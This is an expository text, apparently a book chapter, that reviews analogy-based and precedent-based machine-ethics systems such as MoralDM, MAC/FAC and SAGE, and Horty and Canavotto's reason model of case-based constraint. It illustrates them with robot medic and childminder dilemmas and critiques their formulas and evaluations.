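Falkenhainer and colleagues call each candidate inference a surmise. They built no rules of inference into the engine, so it handles "justifies" like any other relation. The same method can produce odd results. When the engine compares a block on a steel spring with a pendulum, one inference is that the Earth is made of something like steel.

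A general rule would turn the analogy into a proof:

> Whenever a rescuer can treat only one of two people, the rescuer should treat the one who would die sooner without treatment, if treatment would save that person.

With this rule as a premise, the verdict on Adams follows from the facts of the health-pack case without the motorway case, although the motorway case may be why the designers accepted the rule. But cases like the one with the second medic show that the rule is false as it stands. The designers would have to add an exception for those cases, and then another for the next problem someone thought of.

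It would also be enough to know that the two cases are alike in every respect that matters to the verdict. Such cases deserve the same verdict, so the robot should then treat Adams. The engine cannot supply this premise either. It measures how much two descriptions have in common, and it gave a similarity of 0.89 despite a difference that should have reversed the decision.

### Finding a case to compare

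So far we have assumed that the robot already has the motorway case in front of it. In practice it would have to find that case, perhaps among thousands of others, and running the full engine on every stored case would take too long. *MAC/FAC* ("many are called but few are chosen"; Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) solves this with a two-stage search.

The program first reduces each case to a content vector, which lists how often each relation and attribute occurs in it. It compares two cases by multiplying the corresponding entries and adding up the results, which quickly gives a rough estimate of how many local matches the Structure-Mapping Engine would find. The program then sends up to three of the best-scoring cases to the engine for a full comparison.

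A content vector doesn't record who does what to whom, so "Adams is bleeding faster than Baker" and "Baker is bleeding faster than Adams" have the same vector. The engine can tell them apart later, but only in cases that reach it. If the best precedent is the lifeguard's rescue, described in terms of water, waves and going under, it might lose its place to three battlefield cases that mention soldiers, bleeding and health packs but were really about whether someone had stolen supplies. Describing both rescues in general terms, such as "is in greater danger than", would help, but somebody has to choose those terms before anyone knows which comparisons will matter.

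The bias towards surface similarity is deliberate, because Forbus, Gentner and Law were modelling human memory. People in their experiments often recalled superficially similar stories, though Gentner (2025) notes in *Analogy* that researchers have since disputed such findings. A robot doesn't need to copy this weakness. If its case base is small, it can run the full engine on every case, as the original MoralDM did.

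### Merging similar cases

Another way to make surface features matter less is to combine similar cases. SAGE, the Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine, does this as cases arrive. It uses MAC/FAC to find the stored case most like the new one. If their similarity is above a set threshold, it merges them into a generalisation; otherwise it stores the new case separately. Given a sparrow, a thrush, a starling and a finch as examples of birds, SAGE forms something like the concept of a songbird, but a stork may be too different to merge with them.

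A generalisation keeps the facts from all its cases, replaces the individuals with placeholders, and gives each fact a probability equal to the share of cases in which it was true. Suppose the motorway case merges with three others in which a rescuer with one kit treated the more urgent casualty. "The treated person would have died sooner" has a probability of 1, because it was true in all four. "The untreated person had a beard" was true only in the motorway case, so its probability is 0.25. When the engine compares a new case with the generalisation, it ignores facts whose probability is below a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, it ignores the beard but keeps the fact about urgency, so the robot has something close to a rule about urgency without anyone having written one.

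But how common a fact is doesn't show whether it is relevant. If all four rescuers wore a red cross, that irrelevant fact also has a probability of 1. Now suppose there is a fifth case, which a lawyer might consider the most instructive of the five, in which the more urgent casualty refused treatment and the rescuer rightly treated the other one. If this case is similar enough in other ways to join the generalisation, the refusal gets a probability of 0.2 and falls below the cutoff, as the beard did, even though it is relevant.

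### Two bombs in a restaurant

Two stories from a psychology experiment are a much harder test than the beards. In both, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In one, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the other, someone could throw one guest onto the bomb, which would kill that guest and save the nine.

Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person*, gave stories like these to students in Göttingen and analysed 56 students' answers. The four pairs of stories involved a train, a bomb, a virus and a torpedo, and each student read only one version from each pair. Students rated whether the person in the story should act, from 1 ("definitely not") to 6 ("definitely yes"). In all four pairs, they tended to favour an action that redirected the threat and oppose one that moved or used the potential victim, even though the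 same number of people came to harm in both versions.

Suppose a robot's case base contains the patio version with the verdict "throw the bomb", and the robot meets the other version. Both stories have a bomb, nine guests in danger, one further guest, and a throw that kills one person and saves nine. They differ in structure because the bomb is thrown in one and a guest is thrown in the other. To match the things thrown, the engine would have to pair a bomb with a guest, which conflicts with the rest of the match. It will therefore tend to leave this pairing out, keep the larger match and project the verdict that most people reject.

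Blass and Forbus get round this by adding morally important facts to the descriptions before any comparison takes place. Hand-written rules work out, for instance, whether an option violates a protected value, which is a value people refuse to trade off, such as not killing. Each solved case also includes a justification. In a supplement to their paper, Blass and Forbus translate the one for the patio version into English. In substance it runs:

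- Throwing the bomb and doing nothing both violate a protected value.
- Neither option affects significantly more people than the other.
- The person is directly responsible for throwing the bomb, but would not be directly responsible for the results of doing nothing.
- Throwing the bomb prevents a bad outcome.
- The harm it causes is not the means of preventing that outcome.
- Therefore throwing the bomb is right.

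The justification for the other version has the same structure, except that the harm *is* the means of saving the nine and the verdict is the opposite. If the program projects the patio justification onto the guest who would be thrown, it infers that the harm to him is not a means of saving the nine. This contradicts the case description, so the consistency check rejects the mapping.

Much of the moral judgment here comes from the hand-written rules. They rely on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may cause harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not as the means of preventing it. Blass and Forbus acknowledge that the doctrine has critics and use it as the simplest account of the results. Waldmann and Dieterich prefer the explanation that people focus on whatever the action is applied to. Throwing the bomb draws attention to the nine people it would otherwise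 kill, while throwing a guest draws attention to the one person who would otherwise live.

Both explanations give the same answers for the restaurant, but they can differ in other cases. In a further story by Waldmann and Dieterich, a train is heading for a bus with ten passengers. Someone could switch it onto a loop of track, where it would hit a bus with two passengers and stop. Without that second bus, it would go round the loop and hit the ten. The two passengers are a means of saving the ten, but the person acts on the train rather than on them. A designer who encodes means and side effects will match this story with the guest thrown onto the bomb, while one who encodes what the action moves will match it with the bomb thrown onto the patio. The engine can work with either description but provides no way to choose between them.

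It is also unclear which answer the robot ought to reach. Blass and Forbus count the majority's verdict in each version of a story as correct. But Waldmann and Dieterich showed each student only one version because, in pilot research, people who saw both noticed how similar they were and carried their verdict over from one to the other, and the difference between the verdicts disappeared. A surface resemblance may have misled those people, as it would the engine. Or they may have noticed that they had no good reason to treat the two cases differently. If so, the program is being marked against answers that people give up once they compare the cases.

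## Systems that combine moral rules with analogies

In 2008 Dehghani and colleagues presented MoralDM, an early program that resolves moral dilemmas using both rules and past cases. Bruce McLaren's earlier programs Truth-Teller and SIROCCO also compared ethical cases, but only to point out relevant considerations to a human user, whereas MoralDM chooses an option itself. Its designers wanted it to choose as most people do, even in dilemmas where they refuse to save the greater number.

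### Turning a story into logic

The designers' main example is the famine convoy, a dilemma that the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron had given to volunteers. Diverting the convoy would save 1,000 people, but 100 others would die. The volunteers tended to leave it on its route.

Before MoralDM can use the story, somebody has to rewrite it in short, simple sentences. A language program then turns each sentence into logic and asks the experimenter to choose wherever a word could mean several things. Somewhat simplified, the result is:

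- The options are *order* and *inaction*.
- causes(inaction, die(1,000 people))
- causes(order, save(those 1,000 people))
- causes(order, die(100 people))

The researchers used a language program because, if they wrote the logic by hand, they might unintentionally describe each story in whatever way produces the right answer. The program only partly guarded against this, because in one experiment it could not handle 8 of the 12 stories and the researchers wrote the logic for those by hand.

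Next, MoralDM checks whether an option would violate a protected value. *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (Dehghani, 2009) prints the system's list of ten protected values. Each entry pairs a kind of thing with something that must not happen to it. The convoy story matches "person, dying". Other entries pair factory workers with layoffs, and an army with operations in a nature reserve. The army entry looks as if somebody wrote it for one particular test story, so the list of values can also be tailored to the tests.

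### Comparing the outcomes

When a protected value is at stake, people tend to pay less attention to numbers. MoralDM imitates this by treating two quantities *A* and *B* as close or distant, depending on an adjustable number *k*:

- *A* and *B* are close if |*A* − *B*| ≤ *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|).
- They are distant if |*A* − *B*| > *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|).

A higher *k* makes more pairs count as close. If *a* is the smaller number and *b* the larger, the program starts with *k* = 1 − *a*/*b*. It then calculates a modifier, ε, which is *k*/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below one half and (1 − *k*)/*k* otherwise. It adds ε to *k* if a protected value is at stake and subtracts it otherwise.

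For the convoy, the rules in Dehghani's appendix compare the 100 deaths that the order would cause with the 1,000 it would prevent. The difference is 900, *k* starts at 0.9, and ε is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

- With a protected value at stake, *k* rises to about 1.01. The limit is then 1,011, so the outcomes count as close.
- Without one, *k* falls to about 0.79. The limit is then 789, so the outcomes count as distant.

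The worked example in the 2008 paper is different and doesn't fit the formula. Dehghani and colleagues start from the net benefit of each option, which is 900 for diverting the convoy and −900 for doing nothing. This makes *k* 0, so the formula gives an ε of 0, but the example uses an ε of 1. Even an ε of 1 wouldn't work, because the two values are 1,800 apart and the limit would be only 900, whereas the comparison in the appendix makes sense. The main text of the dissertation has the same formula and example. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues also give both in *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, but leave the formula out of *MoralDM*.

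Under this formula, however, any increase in *k* makes the outcomes close, whatever the numbers are, because the starting value of *k* times the larger number always equals the gap between the two numbers (here, 0.9 × 1,000 = 900). If diverting the convoy saved a million people but led to 100 deaths, the program would still treat the outcomes as close, unless something else lowered *k*. The designers wanted the program to be less sensitive to numbers when lives are at stake, but in cases like this one the formula makes it completely insensitive to them.

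The causal structure of the story can lower *k*. MoralDM checks whether someone acts on the threat, such as by throwing the bomb, or on the potential victim, such as by throwing the guest. According to the 2008 paper, the program becomes less sensitive to numbers when someone acts on the threat, but according to the dissertation it becomes more sensitive. The dissertation's account fits the finding that people accept a death more readily when someone redirects a threat to save a larger group.

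### Rules and analogies side by side

MoralDM then gives two modules its description of the story, a note that a protected value is at stake, and the label "close". The modules work at the same time.

The rule module chooses inaction if a protected value is at stake and the outcomes differ only slightly. In all other cases, it chooses the option with the greatest benefit. For the convoy, inaction means leaving it on its route.

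The analogy module uses the Structure-Mapping Engine to compare the story with every solved case in the case base. A solved case counts as a precedent if its similarity score is above a threshold and its outcomes have the same label, here "close". The 2009 version also checks that the agent's intentions match. The module then picks the option with the most precedents, using average similarity to break ties, so three weakly similar precedents for one option can outweigh a single nearly identical precedent for another.

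In the 2008 paper, the precedent for the convoy case is the road-safety budget. The dissertation instead uses a decision about jobs, in which an office kept funding a plant with 50 workers rather than moving the money to one with 500. This decision's similarity score was 0.474, above the threshold of 0.45. Dehghani chose that threshold by trying values between 0.35 and 0.6 on four stories from his own test set. If he had chosen 0.5, the next value up, the convoy case would have lost its closest precedent. It is also debatable whether a decision about 50 jobs should count as evidence about 1,000 lives.

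The program combines the two results as follows:

- If both modules choose the same option, it gives that answer.
- If only one module has an answer, it gives that one.
- If they disagree, it follows the rules.
- If neither has an answer, it gives none.

The rule and analogy modules run in parallel, but analogy affects the answer only when the rules give none. A program that tried the rules first, and looked at past cases only if the rules gave no answer, would therefore produce the same answers. Dehghani changed this in the 2009 version, in which a very similar precedent overrides the rules.

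The rules also never conflict with each other, because the designers wrote them so that at most one can apply to any story. Duties still clash, but the preference for inaction settles the clash before the system uses analogy. The case of the two injured soldiers, Adams and Baker, would be an exception. If the only options are to treat one or the other, neither is an inaction, so the rule can't settle the choice and the robot would have to rely on its past cases.

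### How well MoralDM did

Dehghani and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of volunteers in the original psychology experiments. Two of their tests compared the whole program with each of its modules:

| Test | Whole program | Rules alone | Analogy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 stories from two studies | 8 correct | 8 correct | 5 correct |
| 12 stories from Ritov and Baron | 11 correct | 8 correct | 11 correct |

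In the test with eight stories, analogy failed on three, which the system answered using its rules. It failed on the first story because the case base was still empty, and on two others, including one about a torpedo, because their causal structure was too different from anything in the case base.

In the test with twelve stories, the rules gave no answer for four, and analogy answered three of those correctly. One was about Israeli settlements. The program had no rule stating that some people hold that land sacred, but it found similar stories, such as one in which a nature preserve was a protected value. This is good evidence that decided cases can supply answers where the rules have gaps.

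The whole program did not do better than its better module in either test. Combining the modules was still useful because a different one was better each time, and nobody could be sure in advance which it would be.

The scores are less impressive than they look. Dehghani and colleagues compare them with chance, which is too weak a baseline, even though random guessing would get all eight stories right only once in 256 attempts. Blass and Forbus later chose eight stories for their own test and explained that the right answer in all the others they had was to do nothing. If those others included Ritov and Baron's twelve, as seems likely, a program that always did nothing would have scored 12 out of 12. Solving the twelve by analogy would also have been easy. According to the companion paper, the program could use the other eleven stories, already solved, for each one. If all eleven had the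 same answer, it hardly mattered which one the program matched.

A third test measured how analogy improves with experience. The researchers built a case base from every possible selection of one to seven of the same eight stories, 254 in all. They ran the analogy module, without the rules, on the stories left out of each case base. As the case bases grew, the module answered more stories correctly and left fewer unanswered. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically significant.

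That last result is weak evidence that errors stay level. The researchers calculated the trend from only seven points, one for each size of case base, and with so few points only a very strong trend counts as significant. With seven stored cases, there are only eight stories to test, so the 25% error rate represents two wrong answers. The module got the other six right, so it no longer left any unanswered. For a robot that could ask a human, giving no answer would have been better than giving those two wrong ones.

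During the tests, the researchers added only correct decisions to the case base. A robot in the field would have nobody to check its decisions before it stored them, so its mistakes could become precedents.

### Whose majority?

The answer that counts as correct also depends on whom the researchers ask. Dehghani presented four of Ritov and Baron's stories, including the convoy, to 270 people in Iran. About two thirds of them held human life sacred, and 79% of those people chose to divert the convoy, so MoralDM's answer was wrong by their standard. Many explained that sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one was justified.

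Dehghani then gave the program an extra rule that permits sacrifice for a greater good in cultures that approve of it. With this rule, the program matched the Iranian majority on all four stories. The change was easy to make, but he wrote the rule after seeing the answers, so the match doesn't show that the program could have predicted them.

In the supplement to their paper, Blass and Forbus question whether a majority should decide at all. They imagine a self-driving car approaching a one-lane bridge when a child runs out in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve off a cliff and kill its passenger. They argue that decent people disagree about this and that the car should do what its passenger would have done. Each owner would then need a separate case base, and the right verdict for a robot could depend on who owns it.

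### Eight confusable cases

In the version of MoralDM that Blass and Forbus tested in 2015, rules only add the morally important facts to the description of a case. The system then reaches a verdict by analogy and no longer uses rules to propose one.

Their eight cases form four pairs of nearly identical stories with opposite verdicts, like the two versions of the restaurant bomb. For any case, three of the other seven would therefore give the right verdict and four the wrong one, including the other story in its pair.

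For each case, Blass and Forbus built every possible case base from the other seven. They compared four ways of finding a precedent:

- running the full engine on every stored case
- retrieving individual cases with MAC/FAC, the quicker two-stage search
- using MAC/FAC on generalisations that SAGE had formed by merging similar cases
- using MAC/FAC on both the generalisations and the individual cases

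If every retrieved precedent failed the program's consistency check, it did one more search without them.

Searching the generalisations worked exactly as well as the exhaustive comparison. With seven stored cases, both methods got every case right, as did searching generalisations and cases together. Searching only individual cases was close to perfect with four stored cases but got only 75% right with seven. MAC/FAC returns at most three cases at a time, and with a larger case base, misleading cases can take all the places in both searches.

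None of the four methods ever gave a wrong answer. Every misleading precedent implied something false about the new case, so the consistency check always caught it, and the program was either right or silent. Its accuracy is therefore really a measure of coverage, meaning how often the case base contains a usable precedent. According to the supplement, no method could answer without at least one matching case, and with one they nearly always could. Since three of the seven possible cases match, simple counting gives the share of case bases that contain a match:

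| Stored cases | Case bases with at least one match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 5 to 7 | 100% |

These figures are the best any of the methods could do. The rise in accuracy that Blass and Forbus report mostly follows from them, and accuracy would have risen even if the program had learned nothing from comparing cases.

The consistency check's perfect record also depended on the hand-written rules. The recorded reason for each verdict included whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and the rules had already determined this for the new case. A single extra rule, to act only if the harm is a side effect, would have answered all eight cases without any analogy. Blass and Forbus point out that the program followed this principle although nobody had stated it, but somebody had specified which fact it should use. They describe their results as preliminary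 because the test covered so few cases and only one moral principle.

They also report that the new version did better than the 2008 program on what they describe as the same eight cases. According to Dehghani, however, the eight stories from 2008 included four of Ritov and Baron's, such as the convoy, whereas all eight in 2015 came from Waldmann and Dieterich, which makes the comparison less direct.

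### When analogy proposes and proof tests

Researchers at Rensselaer's RAIR Lab use deduction differently, to test hypotheses that come from analogy. They call this analogico-deductive reasoning. *Analogico-Deductive Generation of Gödel's First Incompleteness Theorem from the Liar Paradox*, by Licato, Govindarajulu and colleagues, applies the method to mathematics. Gödel himself had used the resemblance between the theorem and the paradox.

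The Liar paradox concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't true, then it is. Replacing "true" with "provable" gives "This sentence is not provable." Suppose that a formal system for arithmetic proves only true statements. If it could prove this sentence, the sentence would be false, and the system would have proved a false statement. So the system cannot prove the sentence, which makes the sentence true. There is therefore at least one true statement that the system cannot prove.

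The analogy with the Liar paradox suggests which sentence to look at, but it doesn't show that a sentence of arithmetic can refer to its own provability. Gödel needed an ingenious way of coding sentences as numbers to establish that. The full proof doesn't rely on the analogy. If the analogy had been misleading, the attempt at a proof would have failed and no harm would have been done.

The same safeguard would be very useful for moral verdicts, but there is little evidence that it works for them. The lab reports only that "steps have been taken" on moral reasoning. It lists seven publications on the method, covering subjects such as creativity, children's errors in an analogy task and Gödel's theorem, but none has a moral dilemma in its title. The RAIR Lab's demonstration with the health pack involves a dilemma, but the robot resolves it without consulting past cases, and the lab gives no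 scores to compare with MoralDM's.

### The layers of the Rensselaer robot

The lab's design for a complete robot does include past cases. As Bringsjord and Giancola present it, moral reasoning takes place in four layers, and the robot moves to a slower layer only when it needs to:

1. A very fast, shallow check determines whether the situation calls for moral deliberation at all. Its model is the software framework behind Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.
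2. The robot considers whether it can decide at once on the strength of a past decision in an analogous situation.
3. If analogy gives no confident conclusion, the robot reasons in the deontic cognitive event calculus, the logic from the health-pack demonstration.
4. A further layer adds a logic for statements about what would have happened if things had been different.

The robot's control system, which comes from Tufts, then acts on the solution.

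In this design, proof takes over when an analogy has failed, whereas in the Gödel example proof tests an analogy that has succeeded. If the robot were confident in a wrong analogy, it would therefore stop at the second layer and never run the proof layer. The lab's diagram labels the second layer as analogico-deductive, so that layer may include its own test. But the description leaves the details of all four layers for elsewhere, and doesn't explain what such a test would check.

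No published version of the Rensselaer design places analogy after the slower proof layer. The original proposal calls for that order, which is closer to MoralDM's.

### Which should come first?

The four systems give different weight to a precedent that disagrees with the rules:

| System | Order | If rules and precedent disagree |
|---|---|---|
| MoralDM, 2008 | Both at once | The rules win |
| MoralDM, 2009 | Both at once | A very similar precedent wins; otherwise the rules do |
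| Blass and Forbus, 2015 | Rules add facts, then analogy decides | The rules propose no verdict, but a precedent that implies a falsehood is out |
| Rensselaer layers | Analogy first, then proof | A confident analogy wins, because the proof layer doesn't run |

Suppose a robot medic has the rule "never leave a patient during treatment". In one of its stored cases, a medic left a soldier with a sprained wrist to stop another soldier's bleeding, and reviewers approved of the decision. The robot is now bandaging a wrist when someone nearby starts to bleed heavily. The 2008 version would follow the rule and keep bandaging. The 2009 version and the Rensselaer robot would follow the precedent and help the bleeding person, which is surely better.

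Now suppose the robot's patient also has a chest wound that will reopen if the robot leaves, but the robot's description of the case omits this. The precedent looks as similar as before, so the patients of robots that follow it may die. This time the robot that keeps to its rule does the right thing.

Whether a precedent should override a rule therefore depends on the rule. If everyone expects the rule to have exceptions, past cases are a good way to find them, and a close precedent should be able to override it. But no precedent, however similar, should override a rule that is supposed to hold without exception, such as a ban on killing one patient for another's benefit. All four designs apply one policy to every rule. It would probably be better to mark in advance which rules a precedent may override.

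Time also affects whether a robot should try proof or analogy first. If it turns to past cases only after failing to find a proof, the designer has to set a deadline, because some searches for a proof never end. If the deadline is too late, a patient could die before the robot has looked at any cases. Trying analogy first avoids that problem, but the robot may act on a bad precedent that a proof would have ruled out. Running both at once, as MoralDM does, seems safest where there is enough computing power. When time runs out, the robot can use whichever answer it has, and if it has both, it can check whether they agree.

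### What proof can check when the rules conflict

Suppose a robot uses analogy to reach a proposal to treat Adams rather than Baker, then tests the proposal by deduction, as in the Gödel example. The obvious test, which rejects any proposal that breaks a duty, would reject this one because the robot also has a duty to treat Baker. Treating Baker would break the duty to treat Adams, and treating neither soldier would break both duties, so the test would reject those options too. If a designer replaces the two duties with a single duty to treat at least one soldier, treating Adams and treating Baker both pass the test.

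To confirm that it should treat Adams rather than Baker, the robot would need a premise that favours Adams. If it had one, it could have proved this from the start without an analogy. Arithmetic is different because its axioms already imply many statements that nobody has thought of proving. The analogy helped Gödel find the right statement. The medic has only two options and can easily list both, so it doesn't need an analogy to find them.

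Deduction can do more when the only obstacle is time. A proof may exist that the robot cannot find quickly because it has to consider many possible actions. If a past case suggests one of them, the robot has only that one to test and may find the proof before the deadline. Analogico-deductive reasoning could then work much as it does in mathematics, and the verdict wouldn't depend on the analogy.

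Even when the rules conflict, the robot can use proof to rule out some bad proposals. It can check that one health pack is enough to do what the precedent requires, and that the proposal breaks no rule outside the conflict, such as a rule against taking supplies from a third soldier. The consistency check in Blass and Forbus's program is a simple version of this test.

The robot could also test the reason behind the precedent. If a paramedic treated a driver because the driver would have died sooner, the robot can turn that reason into a temporary rule and apply it to the other cases in its case base. One of them might be the surgeon who passed over the worst casualty to save a patient with better chances. The rule implies that the surgeon acted wrongly, but reviewers approved of the decision. The robot would then find that the reason is too simple before relying on it to choose between Adams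 and Baker.

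## Precedents as constraints on new decisions

MoralDM and its successors use a past case as evidence, and can pass over it when another case looks more similar. Courts are stricter, because a judge who departs from a binding precedent has to point to a relevant difference, and the new decision then becomes a precedent too. A robot bound by the same rules would have to treat like cases alike, so the people around it could predict more of what it does.

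The reason model describes this discipline precisely. John Horty developed it from a proposal by the legal theorist Grant Lamond, partly in work with the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon. In this model, a precedent ranks the reason for its verdict above the opposing reasons in that case, and later decisions must be consistent with that ranking.

Horty, Ilaria Canavotto and Eric Pacuit have been adapting the model to machine ethics. According to a summary of one of Canavotto's talks in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), the model is appealing because nobody has to write a complete moral code in advance. The robot's moral knowledge can build up piecemeal from decisions that different people make in particular circumstances. The talk discussed a robot childminder as a possible application. When Canavotto spoke on the subject again that November, the University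 of Maryland's *Ilaria Canavotto / Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023) still described parts of it as work in progress.

### Factors, reasons and priorities

*The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (Canavotto and Horty, 2023) uses a family to illustrate how precedents work outside the law. Jack and Jo have two children, Emma and Max, who sometimes ask for ice cream. Each parent respects the other's earlier decisions. If they buy a robot childminder, it has to respect those decisions too.

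A factor is a relevant fact that counts for one side of a decision. For example, folding clothes and making the bed count in favour of ice cream, while throwing toys, being inattentive in class and interrupting the teacher count against it. A reason is any set of factors that all favour the same side.

A case has three parts:

- the facts, which are all the factors present on both sides
- a rule, which gives a reason for the winning side that was present in the facts
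- the outcome.

On Monday, Emma folded her clothes and made her bed, but she didn't pay attention in class and threw her toys on the floor. Jo let her have ice cream "because you folded your clothes".

Let *R* be the reason in the rule. The case ranks a reason *V* for the winning side above a reason *W* for the losing side if *V* includes every factor in *R* and every factor in *W* was present in the facts. Jo's decision therefore ranks folding clothes above inattention, throwing toys, and the two together. It also ranks folding clothes *and* making the bed above them, since adding a favourable factor cannot weaken a reason. It doesn't rank making the bed alone above them, because Jo didn't rely on that. It doesn't rank anything above interrupting the teacher, because Emma hadn't interrupted.

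The ranking has no numbers, so Jo never has to work out how much a folded shirt is worth, whereas some systems learn numerical weights from cases. A robot with prioritised default rules could take its priorities from such a ranking.

A case base contains all the rankings of its cases. It is inconsistent if it ranks *V* above *W* and also *W* above *V*. If the case base is consistent, the robot may make a decision for a stated reason only if adding that decision keeps the case base consistent. A verdict is compulsory if the robot has no permitted way to reach the opposite one.

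### One forced verdict and one distinguished case

On Tuesday, Max asks the robot for ice cream. He has folded his clothes but was inattentive in class. His inattention is the only reason to refuse, and refusing would mean ranking it above folding clothes. Jo has already ranked them the other way round, so the robot must say yes.

On Wednesday, Max has again folded his clothes and been inattentive, but this time he also interrupted his teacher. The robot may now refuse as long as it cites the interruption, because citing inattention alone would still contradict Jo's decision. Distinguishing a precedent means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a relevant way, and here one added factor is enough. The robot may also say yes, since Jo's decision doesn't imply that interrupting a teacher is serious.

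Suppose it refuses. On Thursday, Emma has folded her clothes and interrupted her teacher, and the robot must refuse her too.

| Request | For | Against | What the precedents require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Emma | folded clothes, made bed | inattentive, threw toys | Nothing yet; Jo says yes because of the clothes |
| Tuesday, Max | folded clothes | inattentive | Yes |
| Wednesday, Max | folded clothes | inattentive, interrupted teacher | Either; the robot refuses because of the interruption |
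| Thursday, Emma | folded clothes | interrupted teacher | No |

Horty also describes a more cautious account, the result model, which does not use the stated reasons. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) presents it as a model of *a fortiori* reasoning, in which a precedent settles a new case only if the new case supports the same outcome at least as strongly. The new case must have every factor that supported the precedent's outcome and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. For example, if a child of eight may walk to school alone along a quiet road, so may a child of ten.

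On the result model, the robot could refuse Max on Tuesday. Emma had made her bed and Max hadn't, so his request isn't at least as strong as hers, even though Jo never mentioned the bed. The robot could also say yes to Emma on Thursday, because Wednesday's refusal involved inattention as well as the interruption. The result model therefore leaves the robot freer, which is an advantage if people state their reasons carelessly but a drawback if they state them carefully.

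According to *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), the result model is a special case of the reason model, in which the rule includes every factor on the winning side. The paper also translates cases into logical formulas and proves that a new decision respects a consistent set of precedents exactly when all the formulas can be true together. A robot that reasons by proof could therefore use its existing logical tools to check its decisions against precedents.

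### When precedents contradict each other

Any large case base is likely to contain contradictions, especially if several people contribute to it. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example about trade secrets. In one case the plaintiff wins. In another the facts favour the plaintiff even more, but the defendant wins. A third case is at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, so the *a fortiori* rule requires a verdict for each side.

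The original reason model assumes that the case base is consistent, so it doesn't cover this situation. Without that assumption, a single contradiction in the case base would rule out every decision, because the model allows a decision only if the resulting case base is consistent. The medic with one health pack had the opposite problem, because it could prove from its contradictory duties that everything was permissible.

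Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a revision Horty had suggested to the rule that a decision must keep the case base consistent. The revised rule requires only that a decision add no new inconsistency. If the case base is already consistent, the two rules are equivalent.

She illustrates the repair with people who moved abroad and want to pay their income tax there. Mr A had a permanent job in the new country but lost because he had spent only one month there. Mrs B had also spent only one month there, but she had a bank account as well as a permanent job, and she won because of the job. The two decisions contradict each other about whether a permanent job outweighs a short stay.

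Mr C has a permanent job in the new country, has spent one month there, and still owns a house at home. Canavotto shows that he must lose. A decision in his favour would rank the job above the short stay and the house together, but the decision in Mr A's case ranked them the other way round. This contradiction would be new, because Mrs B had no house at home and so her case doesn't support ranking the job above both. The court can rule against Mr C without working out which of the two earlier decisions was mistaken.

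Canavotto proves that every situation has at least one permitted decision, however inconsistent the case base is. The proof below is slightly simplified and uses ice cream in place of tax.

1. Suppose the robot considers refusing, and cites every factor against the treat.
2. If this would create a new inconsistency, the refusal must clash with some earlier approval. The reason for that approval must be among today's favourable factors, and all of today's unfavourable factors must have been present then too.
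3. Now suppose the robot approves instead, and cites every factor in favour. This ranks today's favourable factors above today's unfavourable ones.
4. The earlier approval already did that. It needed only some of today's favourable factors to outweigh all of today's unfavourable ones.
5. Approving therefore adds no ranking that the case base didn't already contain, so it cannot create a new inconsistency.

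At least one of the two options, approving or refusing, is always permitted, so if the robot may not refuse, it may approve. The robot also never has contradictory obligations, because it must approve only when it may not refuse, and must refuse only when it may not approve.

**What the check costs.** Applying the definition directly would be slow. With *m* factors on one side and *n* on the other, there are 2<sup>*m*+*n*</sup> pairs of opposing reasons to compare, which is more than a million for ten factors on each side. Canavotto found a shortcut that uses only the cases themselves. A proposed decision is forbidden exactly when it has a defeater and no supporter:

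- A *defeater* is an earlier case with the opposite outcome, whose reason is present in the new situation, and in which the reason now proposed was also present.
- A *supporter* is an earlier case with the same outcome, whose reason is part of the reason now proposed, and which had all the opposing factors of the new situation.

If *p* earlier cases reached the opposite verdict to the one proposed and *q* reached the same verdict, the check takes at most *p* + 2*q* comparisons. For a proposed approval and a case base with 400 refusals and 600 approvals, that is at most 1,600. To find out which verdicts the earlier cases allow, the robot needs to run the check only once per verdict, citing every factor that favours it, because adding factors to a reason never makes it easier to defeat or harder to support. Here the two checks together take at most 3,000 comparisons between short lists. Unlike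 a search for a proof, which may never end, the check always finishes, but the robot first has to recognise which factors are present.

*When Precedents Clash* (2024) deals with contradictions by discarding some cases. Lawyers call a decision *per incuriam* when the court disregarded a binding precedent from a higher court, and the model can drop such decisions. A robot childminder could likewise drop any of its own decisions that overlooked a ruling by the parents. This would keep some of the robot's mistakes from becoming precedents, but it wouldn't help when Jack and Jo contradict each other, because neither outranks the other.

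### When both verdicts are permitted

Under Canavotto's result, the robot must decide one way, must decide the other way, or may do either. With an empty case base, it may always do either. A single new factor on the losing side can be enough to free it from a precedent.

This is a serious limitation for the robot medic. Suppose Adams is bleeding faster, Baker has better chances of survival, and no precedent ranks one factor above the other. The medic no longer has contradictory obligations, because each man's injury is now a factor in favour of treating him that other factors can outweigh, not proof of an absolute duty. But the medic may treat either man, and the precedents don't settle which. The guarantee also depends on there being exactly two outcomes, as in a lawsuit, so the model doesn't cover a third option, such as cutting the health pack in half.

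The number of factors on the designer's list affects how often precedents force a verdict. A short list makes many situations look alike, so precedents often force a verdict, but perhaps on the basis of a crude description. Precedents seldom do so when the list is long, because nearly every emergency then contains something new. The dilemmas that people find hardest tend to have unusual features, so precedents would often give a robot with a long list no guidance in the cases where it most needed it.

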